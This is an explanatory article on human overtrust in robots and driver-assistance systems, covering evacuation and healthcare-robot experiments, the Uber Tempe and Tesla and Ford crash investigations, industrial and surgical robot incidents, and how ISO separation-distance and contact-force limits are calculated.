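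Booth and colleagues count every case in which the robot got through the dormitory door as overtrust. That definition is broad, since people also hold doors open out of politeness. Robots may also get no more trust than human strangers do. The paper cites an American government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, but the dormitory experiment did not test a human stranger for comparison. Novelty probably played a part as well, and one participant admitted she let the robot in only to post the video on Snapchat. Trust still seems to have mattered, because people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to let the robot in (a correlation of 0.38).

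### A medication reminder and a robot dog

Two recent studies tested how people respond to robots that give wrong or doubtful information. In the first, *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) showed 176 online participants a video of a family healthcare robot. The robot tells a fictional user that it is four o'clock and time for his medication, but he remembers that he should take it at five. Participants imagined themselves as the user and decided what to do. The robot's time was chosen by 113 participants and the remembered time by 53, while 10 gave other answers.

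The researchers also varied how much the robot explained. In the high-transparency videos, it said its records showed that someone had changed the schedule on an iPad through the family's shared account. In the low-transparency videos, it only stated the time. Most people followed the robot in both versions, 52 of 88 with the explanation and 61 of 88 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers describe a tendency towards overtrust at both levels of transparency.

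But the explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong. Without it, half of the participants thought the user had most likely made a mistake, such as misremembering the time. With it, only 22 per cent thought so, and the most common belief was that someone else had altered the robot's information. Of the people who blamed the user, 87 per cent followed the robot, compared with 46 per cent of those who blamed the robot and 34 per cent of those who suspected someone else. Wang and colleagues stress how many people followed the robot despite their suspicions, but most people with such suspicions did not follow it. The explanation may have had a modest effect on decisions, but the sample was too small to confirm one.

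The majority may not have made a mistake. The video never establishes which time is correct, and people do forget when to take their medicine. The participants were also only told about the memory, whereas a real patient might feel sure of her own. Calling their choice overtrust assumes that they relied on the robot more than it deserved, but the experiment contains no information about how often the robot is wrong.

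The second study has a clearer standard, because the robot gave answers that the researchers knew to be false. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, a paper for the field's main conference in 2026, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 undergraduates work with a robot dog. First, the students and the dog took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes that carried the key to a coded message. The dog found useful cubes for half of the students and mostly failed for the other half. It also followed some students along, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't, while with the others it kept its distance and showed no reaction.

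The students then solved nine visual puzzles. Before each answer, the dog stood beside the option it recommended, and on five of the harder puzzles it recommended a wrong one. Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog chose its wrong answers about as often as students who had worked with a competent dog. Students whose dog had been incompetent and inattentive chose them less often. This difference was only just significant, but the trust questionnaire showed the same pattern much more strongly. In interviews, 68 per cent of the students with the incompetent, attentive dog expressed high trust in it, compared with 30 per cent of those with the incompetent, inattentive dog.

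Manor and colleagues had told the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, but the warning did not prevent the effect. They acknowledge that the results might have differed if the tasks had meaningful consequences. Students lost nothing by copying a wrong answer to a puzzle they couldn't solve anyway.

They also think attentiveness may be useful. In their example, a warehouse robot arm leans towards a worker and makes cheerful gestures, which may preserve his trust despite occasional errors. This seems a bad idea for a machine that can injure him. A worker who sees the arm move when it shouldn't needs to become more careful, and friendly gestures that restore his trust would make that less likely.

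### Staged danger and real danger

None of these participants faced the danger the experiment simulated, and some of them probably realised this. According to Wagner's slides, participants gave the staged fire low scores for realism, although their confusion scores changed noticeably. A student who suspects that the alarm is part of the study has little to lose by following the robot. He may even think he is supposed to follow it, because the researchers told participants at the start that a robot would guide them to a meeting room. If he also assumes that a university wouldn't let its robot lead him into a fire, he is right, and his trust in the researchers is well calibrated. An observer who only sees him follow the robot can't distinguish this trust from overtrust in the robot.

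This objection weakens the result but does not refute it. People in a real office block might also assume that the owner would never have installed a guide robot that leads people astray. They would be trusting the institution behind the robot, as the students may have done, although the owner, unlike the researchers, could not stop the fire at will. This kind of assumption may explain the authority that Georgia Tech's researchers attribute to the robot. The dormitory experiment avoids part of the problem because its participants had no contact with the researchers until after they had met the robot.

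Hidden operators drove the robots in the staged fire, at the dormitories and in the search for cubes, and *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a remotely driven robot in a later evacuation experiment. Participants who guess that a person is in control may be trusting that person rather than the robot. Booth and colleagues asked participants in the dormitory study whether they thought the robot was acting autonomously. The answer did not predict whether they let it in, although 61 per cent of those who suspected an operator spoke to the robot, compared with 33 per cent of those who thought it was autonomous. This is some reassurance for the dormitory study, but it doesn't show that suspecting an operator has no effect on whether people follow a robot in a fire.

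Most of the physical experiments also relied on students, who tend to be young and healthy. The people most at risk from a care robot are older or ill, and they may defer to a machine more than students do or be more wary of it. Wang and colleagues studied an older group, with an average age of 41, but only showed them a video. Booth and colleagues say their study needs repeating with other populations, places and robots.

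Larger and more realistic experiments are hard to run. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), Wagner's group acknowledges that its work left many factors unexplored and calls physical evacuation experiments daunting because the emergency must be as realistic as possible. The group considers virtual reality as an alternative, which would allow more frightening scenes without real smoke. But people who abandon a faulty robot on a screen might also abandon it in a headset, so researchers would first have to show that people in a headset behave as participants did in the physical hallway.

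Ethics also limits how realistic these experiments can be. An ethics board approved the staged fire, in which the researchers deceived participants about the purpose of the study and surprised them with an alarm. A more convincing fire would give better evidence, but it would also frighten people more and might make someone run and fall. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2021 review of such experiments, calls for close attention to the ethical consequences of the technology. Deception also creates practical problems. Booth and colleagues interviewed people after each encounter, sometimes running after those who had avoided the door, and let them choose whether to be in the study. As word spread through the dormitories, they had to exclude about ten people who had already heard about the study.

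It is also unclear which way the lack of real danger biases the results. Someone whose life is at stake has more to lose by following a robot with a bad record, so a real fire might make people more sceptical of it. But adding smoke and a physical robot seemed to make people more compliant than they had been in on-screen simulations, and real fear might increase that effect. No ethics board would approve an experiment that put people in real danger to find out, so the evidence has to come mostly from accidents.

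## Accidents in which reliance played a part

Most of the detailed evidence about real accidents comes from cars that partly drive themselves. These cars record their own speed and steering, some film the driver, and public agencies investigate the worst crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents without assigning blame, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls. The drivers in these cases were in real danger, with no researchers nearby to keep them safe.

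### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the collision.

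The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also could not represent a pedestrian who intended to cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to take control. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not to reduce the severity of the impact.

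The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

According to the NTSB, the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a driver who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The timing therefore fits the argument about overtrust, which requires that an attentive operator could have responded in time.

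It is less clear that the operator overtrusted the car. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor and blamed automation complacency, a loss of vigilance that Aroyo and colleagues distinguish from overtrust. Her job was to catch the system's failures, so she presumably knew it could fail, though she may have underestimated how often. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and people get worse at detecting failures as they become rarer.

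Uber had removed other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre later restaged the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras inside the cars would have shown operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. Uber also relied too much on the operator, since it expected one person to stay alert to a machine that seldom required her to intervene, a task the investigators say humans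 do very poorly.

### Tesla's Autopilot

The Tempe operator was an employee testing a prototype, whereas Tesla sells Autopilot to the public. The system keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver must supervise it constantly.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation that covered 956 crashes. The investigators set aside 489 of them, because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They divided the other 467 into three groups:

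- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or reduce the impact.
- In 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally disengaged the automatic steering.
- In 145 crashes, the car left the road where tyres had little grip, for example in the wet.

The frontal collisions, 45 per cent of the total, are the clearest sign of misplaced reliance. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to act but did not brake or steer away. Earlier in the investigation, NHTSA had studied collisions with emergency vehicles at the roadside. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that those vehicles or their crews were visible for an average of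 eight seconds before impact. In 11 of the crashes, data showed that drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, even though their hands were on the wheel. Tesla's system checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, which is evidently a poor measure of whether they were watching the road.

The other two groups are harder to interpret. A driver who nudges the steering wheel and doesn't notice that the automatic steering has turned off trusts a function that is no longer running. This is a failure of specificity, and the driver's general opinion of Autopilot may have been accurate. On slippery roads, some of the cars might have slid off the road no matter who was steering. NHTSA still considers these crashes relevant, because the drivers were using Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations.

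NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 crashes, which killed 14 people. The agency blamed the design. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving, which encouraged confidence, but its checks on drivers' attention were weak. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, about two million cars, to improve the warnings. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

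NHTSA had closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot without identifying a defect trend. It noted then that Tesla had begun to disable Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored its alerts. That safeguard must have seemed more adequate then than it did after 956 crashes.

NHTSA later concluded from crash data, vehicle tests, expert assessments and published research that drivers expected more of the car than it could do. It therefore largely inferred drivers' expectations from their behavior, and the crash data can't distinguish drivers who misjudged the car from those who knew its limits and looked away anyway.

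### Two crashes in hands-free cars

Later systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads while a camera checks where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes eight days apart in early 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles per hour and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit a stationary car and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of those two cars. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered before the impact.

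In both cases, the NTSB found weaknesses in how Ford's system monitored the driver. The San Antonio driver kept looking at the car's central screen, but each brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. In Philadelphia, the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in the same line of sight.

The investigators blamed overreliance in both crashes, but it seems to explain much more of the San Antonio crash. According to Collision Repair Mag, they found that the driver there was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and that this stemmed from overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia, the NTSB listed alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, as well as probable phone use, overreliance on the system and misuse of it. The driver was also going about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. A driver that impaired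 and going that fast might well have crashed in an ordinary car.

Drivers who were paying attention could avoid the collisions, though not easily. In San Antonio, the car ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles but lost control and hit the barriers.

In these crashes, others were hurt more seriously than the people who had stopped watching. Both Ford drivers had only minor injuries, and all three people who died in the Ford crashes were in other vehicles. The Uber operator was not hurt.

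### Drivers who overrode the system

In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides Leon. She and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had parked to look at the stars when a Tesla hit their vehicle. The driver, George McGee, gave unusually direct evidence of what he had expected from the car. He testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Michigan Public, 2025), and had believed the car would warn him if it saw something in front of it (Fortune, 2025).

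However, ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death* reports that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system. If he didn't realise this, he may have trusted the car to do something that it could sometimes do but that he was preventing. He also testified after the event, when anyone in his position would have reason to want to share the blame. But he had already settled with the Benavides family, so he had less to gain from sharing the blame than a defendant would.

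The jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share came to more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The case is still on appeal. The plaintiffs argue that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, September 2026), while Tesla blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, November 2026). The two sides disagree about whether McGee's trust was his own mistake or one that Tesla encouraged. Fortune describes a similar dispute in California, where in August 2025 the motor vehicles department was seeking to withdraw Tesla's licence to sell cars, partly over product names that it considered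 misleading.

A later crash in Texas shows why first accounts need caution. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 into Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In July, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable product, which also requires supervision. In November, SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* still attributed the crash to a Tesla "on autopilot". The override makes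 it much less likely that the driver simply left everything to the car, though McGee's testimony suggests that an override doesn't rule out misplaced reliance.

NHTSA is also investigating mistakes by Full Self-Driving itself. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reproduces a news agency report on an inquiry that began in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million cars. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, including 14 crashes and 23 injured people. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* reports that NHTSA moved another inquiry, about poor visibility, to a more advanced stage in March 2026, covering 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal. Both inquiries concern whether the system fails, which is the first premise of the argument about overtrust, but they don't establish what the drivers believed.

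Soha also describes videos of Tesla drivers who appear to be asleep, and owners who cover the cabin camera with a folded banknote. Drivers who cover the camera have presumably thought about the risk and decided to rely on the car anyway. The videos show that some people do this, but not how many.

### Factories and operating theatres

In factories, trust in the robot's abilities seems to explain fewer of the deaths. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years in a national census of fatal workplace injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 83 per cent of cases, and in 78 per cent the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Many of those workers were maintaining the robot.

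A technician who climbs into a robot's enclosure to clear a jam may wrongly believe that the power is off. He is relying on that belief, but his mistake is about a switch, not about how well the arm can weld or detect people. A lock on the power supply would protect him better than a more accurate view of the robot. The same is true if a guard is missing or a worn part gives way. These cases belong to ordinary machine safety, and counting them as overtrust would stretch the term to cover almost any injury caused by a robot.

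The figures may change as factories replace fences with robots that sense people nearby. A worker beside a collaborative arm has to judge what it can detect, like the worker in Sanneman and Shah's example. Layne's count ends in 2017 and mostly involves stationary robots, so it may not reflect the risks of newer machines.

Surgical robots have a much longer list of incidents. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 patient injuries and 8,061 equipment malfunctions. The malfunctions included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient, electrical sparks, and instruments moving when they shouldn't have.

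Trust explains little about an accident in which a damaged instrument sparks, because the anaesthetised patient cannot intervene and the surgeon, who controls the instruments from a console, may have no warning. A surgeon could still overtrust the robot by attempting an operation too difficult for their level of training on it, but a malfunction report is unlikely to show this. A death in the reports was also not necessarily caused by the robot, since some patients die from their illness or from risks that any operation carries.

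Alemzadeh and colleagues also compared the reports with the number of operations and found about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 procedures, a rate that stayed fairly constant. Researchers can calculate this rate because hospitals count operations, but comparable counts of use exist for very few other robots.

### Humanoids

Humanoids have hardly any accident record yet. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in July 2026 mentions two recent mishaps that spread online. One humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers said they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed anyone.

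That statement comes from companies with an interest in the answer, and few humanoids have worked close to people so far. Agility, one of the better-known makers, has robots in a car-parts factory, but they work inside a plexiglass cage. Even if 1,000 humanoids worked among people for a year without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as about three serious injuries per 1,000 robots a year (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

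The people quoted by Mint worry most about falls. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Stopping a factory arm usually makes it safer, but a two-legged robot that loses power can topple onto someone nearby. The German company Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid will try to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself. Dexmate, an American company, puts its robots on heavy wheeled bases instead. An ISO panel is working on a standard for the problem.

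A fall would begin as a mechanical failure whether or not anyone trusted the robot, but trust might affect how close people choose to stand. A person within reach of a falling robot may have only about a second to get clear. Someone who has seen a humanoid dance or hand out snacks without trouble may not know that it falls over when its power fails. The child who was kicked was within the robot's reach, but it isn't clear whether anyone had considered that risk and dismissed it.

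### What accident reports leave out

Even for cars, the American data are incomplete. Makers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a driver assistance system was active within the 30 seconds before the impact. The NTSB found that makers differed in how many incidents they reported and where their information came from, and concluded that NHTSA's data are "likely not comprehensive". Ford's cars, for instance, did not transmit direct signs of a crash such as airbag deployment. A company that monitors its cars closely will learn of more crashes, and may therefore look more dangerous than a rival that learns of fewer.

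The public also sees only part of what the makers report. On 31 May 2026, a Tesla near Naples, Florida, hit an overturned truck and a man who had stopped to help its driver, and three people died. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. It withheld the software version and its description of the crash as confidential business information, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, which relays reporting by the news site Electrek. The report appeared among September's filings, more than three months after the crash. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* describes another fatal crash in the same county in September and cautions that an active system is not necessarily the cause.

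Electrek has counted 4,669 crash reports from Tesla since 2019, 69 of them fatal. The highest monthly total was 264, in September 2026. A rise like that could mean the system is getting worse, drivers are paying less attention, or just that more people are using it. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many miles people drove with the system engaged, and on what kinds of road. Motorways have fewer hazards per mile than city streets, so even a crash rate per mile can be misleading if drivers use the system mainly on motorways.

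Accident reports also leave out the failures that people corrected. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 1,000 dangerous errors, 900 while the driver is watching and 100 while the driver isn't. If watchful drivers avoid 95 per cent of the resulting crashes and inattentive drivers avoid 10 per cent, there will be 45 crashes with watchful drivers and 90 with inattentive ones. Two-thirds of the crashes would involve inattention, although drivers were inattentive during only a tenth of the errors. In this example, inattention makes a crash 18 times as likely after an error. But an investigator who has only the 135 crash files can't calculate that, and might wrongly conclude that most of the fleet's drivers had stopped watching.

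## How physical safety is measured

Makers and researchers test robots before anyone relies on them. They list the ways a robot could injure someone, set a limit for each, and measure whether the robot stays within it. They test in advance because accident records grow only after someone gets hurt and leave out the failures that people caught in time.

### From hazard list to test result

Pagliarani and colleagues apply this procedure to a humanoid with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The work has five steps:

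1. Describe the people, the task and the permitted contact. Patients, visitors and nurses will all come near this robot, and they differ in how frail they are and how quickly they can pull away.
2. List the hazards and estimate how severe and how probable each one is. Here they include knocks from blunt or sharp parts, pinched fingers, spills and falls.
3. Set a limit for each group of people, and decide how often the robot may exceed it over a stated period. If the robot can't tell which group someone belongs to, it should apply a cautious limit.
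4. Measure or predict the highest forces the robot can produce across its whole reach, at different speeds and with different loads.
5. Decide what the robot does when it is about to exceed a limit, and change the design if it fails the test. The designers might add padding or cover the gaps around the joints. They then test again, because a softer arm may be worse at holding up a full cup.

The severity of harm is usually easier to measure than its probability. A sensor can record how hard an arm hits, but the chance of a hit depends on how often people reach into the arm's path and how often its protective functions fail. Engineers therefore require those functions to be very reliable. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition generally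 required safety functions such as a protective stop to meet "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The 2025 edition sets a minimum level for each function.

ISO recognises four ways for people to share a workspace with a robot. The robot can stand still while someone is close, or a person can guide it by hand. The other two methods let the person and the robot keep working, with the robot either keeping its distance or limiting how hard it can hit. ISO detailed these two methods in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, and moved them into ISO 10218 in 2025.

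### Keeping a distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot must stop before anyone can touch it while it is moving. Light curtains or scanners usually watch the area, and the robot brakes if a person comes closer than the protective separation distance. ISO calculates this distance as a sum:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a hand or other body part can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

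In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) worked this out for a robot arm that moved at up to 1 metre per second while a person beside it replaced one of the objects it was handling.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.43 s) | 0.85 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.5 m/s × 0.43 s | 0.22 |
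| Reach before detection | None in this set-up | 0 |
| Error in the person's position | Added separately | 0 |
| Error in the robot's position | From the arm's repeatability | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 1.17 |

The braking distance is calculated from the robot's average speed while it slows down, which is correct if it brakes evenly. Svarny and colleagues acknowledge that this is less cautious than ISO's method. If the robot moved at full speed for the whole 0.43 seconds, it would travel 0.43 metres, and the total would be about 1.38 metres. The researchers also added at least 11 centimetres for the parts of the body and the robot that extend beyond the points their camera tracked.

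Nearly three-quarters of the 1.17 metres comes from the person's walking, so a robot that stops sooner can work much closer to people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of a robot that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. Its separation distance is 0.236 metres, before any allowance for the sensor's errors or blind spots. However, the example assumes that the robot moves at 5 metres per second and brakes within 5 centimetres. If it braked evenly over the 100 milliseconds, it would travel 25 centimetres, and the separation distance would be about 0.44 metres.

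Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, to find how fast a robot may move when a person is a given distance away. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives an equation for this that assumes steady braking. With Svarny and colleagues' figures, and no allowance for errors, the arm could move at 1 metre per second when the person is 1.16 metres away, but only about half that speed at 0.6 metres. Within 16 centimetres it would have to be still, because a walking person covers that distance before the robot begins to brake. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that continuously calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach, which lets the robot keep working with someone about 20 centimetres away. The methods need an uninterrupted measurement of the person's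 position.

All of these distances assume that people walk. A child who runs at 3 metres per second would cover 1.59 metres while Svarny and colleagues' arm reacted and stopped, so the separation distance would have to be about 1.9 metres. Even then, the rule would only ensure that the robot had stopped by the time the child reached it. To show that safety depends on the people and the surroundings as well as on the robot, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* what a robot could do to remain safe if someone ran into it while it was standing still.

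Humanoids are harder to assess because they can't always stop at once. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes placing a light curtain at the edge of a humanoid's work area. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride, so the engineers had to use the longest time they measured to set the distance between the curtain and the robot. Each extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres to that distance. The humanoid can also walk towards the curtain and anyone approaching from the other side. The paper therefore presents its distance as a worst-case estimate and doesn't claim it is certified.

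### Limiting the force of contact

For tasks that require a robot to come within reach of a person, such as handing over a cup of tea, it can't stay 1.17 metres away, so its makers need the other method, power and force limiting. The robot may touch people, but it must not press or hit them harder than a limit that depends on the part of the body. Designers can meet the limit with lighter arms, rounded edges, soft surfaces and lower speeds.

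ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part that can't move away, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, it strikes a body part that is free to recoil. Zanella and colleagues explain that ISO counts a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second, and that it permits at least twice the force allowed for clamping because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

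*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the limits for three regions, along with the stiffness and mass that ISO assigns to each:

| Body region | Permitted force (clamping) | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |

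A newton (N) is a unit of force, and 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. Pressure has separate limits because the same force does more damage through a narrow edge than through a flat pad.

A robot's controller sets its speed, so engineers have to convert these forces into speeds. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion from a simple model, in which the moving part of the robot is one mass, the body part is another, and the flesh between them is a spring. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The energy stored in the spring at that moment is ½μv², where v is the speed of impact and μ combines the two masses (their product divided by their sum). A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

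v = F / √(μk)

For a blow to the chest, Svarny and colleagues used half the arm's 23.9 kilograms as its moving mass, which makes μ about 9.2 kilograms. They assumed a contact area of one square centimetre, where the pressure limit for a brief impact allows 240 newtons. The formula then gives 0.50 metres per second, and they set the arm to 0.42 to be cautious.

The formula gives very different speeds for a free hand and a trapped one. A free hand weighs so little that the arm pushes it aside, and with a limit of 280 newtons for a brief knock, the same arm could hit it at about 1.35 metres per second. If the hand is trapped flat against a table, the table in effect adds its mass to the hand's, and with the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the permitted speed falls to about 0.15 metres per second. A tester who considered only free hands would therefore allow a speed about nine times too high for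 a trapped one. The arm's motors might also keep pushing after the first contact, which the formula leaves out.

Svarny and colleagues combined the two methods. Their robot arm ran at full speed until the person came near, then slowed to 0.42 metres per second, and stopped only if the person's head came within 0.60 metres. The arm finished its task faster this way than under any other collaborative arrangement they tried. But the depth camera that tracked the person was not certified for safety use, so a factory could not have relied on it in place of a light curtain.

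### Where the limits come from

The permitted forces are based on studies of injury and pain. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from DGUV, Germany's federation of statutory accident insurers, researchers first searched the literature and databases for injuries caused by external force. The University of Mainz then mapped people's pain thresholds by pressing a small angular plunger against them. The Mainz study tested 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults, according to Zanella and colleagues.

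*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Mainz results support only the pressure limits for clamping by a fairly sharp part. ISO's committee used the literature to estimate the limits for blunt contact and for impacts, and regarded those limits as preliminary. DGUV (2019) also described most of the limits as provisional. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO nevertheless carried the limits over unchanged in 2025.

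Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 places on the body to provide better figures for when contact becomes painful. To imitate clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod against the person at one millimetre per second. The person held a switch and pressed it further when the pressure first became slightly painful, which made the rod spring back. To imitate a collision, the researchers swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms at the person, a little faster each time, until the person said that it hurt. Participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. The doctors involved ruled out one place, the neck muscle, because they feared injuring the nerves beneath it.

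The researchers found that men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so a limit for a mixed workforce depends on who works there. They also cautioned that real tissue is more complicated than the spring that represents it in the formula, although other studies have found that the formula estimates peak force well.

Using pain as the standard seems cautious, since people usually feel pain well before an injury. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* supports this. Its participants began to feel pain below ISO's limits and could bear forces above them, and very few of those who reached their maximum had even minor bruises. But the paper also mentions that ISO's limits correspond to the third quartile of people's thresholds. If so, three-quarters of the people tested would feel some pain before the force reached the limit, so a robot that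 complies with the standard can still slightly hurt most of the people it touches.

ISO's rules are stricter for the head and neck, where they allow no impacts at all, according to slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites a study in which a blow to the shoulder muscle became painful at about 272 newtons from a cylinder but only 168 from a wedge. This difference matters for robot hands because they have narrow fingertips and hold tools. The survey found no standard that covers the ways a hand with several fingers could pinch or crush someone.

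It is also unclear how far limits based on healthy adults apply to anyone else. ISO's (2025) standard for industrial robot applications does not cover healthcare or places open to the public. A care-home designer who applies the 140-newton figure to an 85-year-old's hand is using it for a group the Mainz researchers did not study. An 85-year-old's skin may tear at a force that would only annoy a factory worker. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want each safety claim to state whom it covers.

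### Measuring a contact

Since 2025, ISO has required companies that install force-limited robots to measure the forces and pressures of contact. They press or strike the robot against an instrument whose springs and padding imitate flesh. A protocol from the European project COVR (2021) covers the case in which a robot clamps a person against an obstacle. The tester records force and pressure over time and checks them against the limits. If the robot moves quickly, the recording may show a sharp peak followed by a steady level, each with its own limit.

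The result depends heavily on where the tester measures. A robot arm can hit a person with its elbow, wrist or gripper, from many directions and in many postures, and nobody can test every combination. Hartmann and colleagues note that installers have to pick the critical points from experience. They suggest that simulations could find the worst points first and reduce the number of physical tests needed, but the simulations would need checking too.

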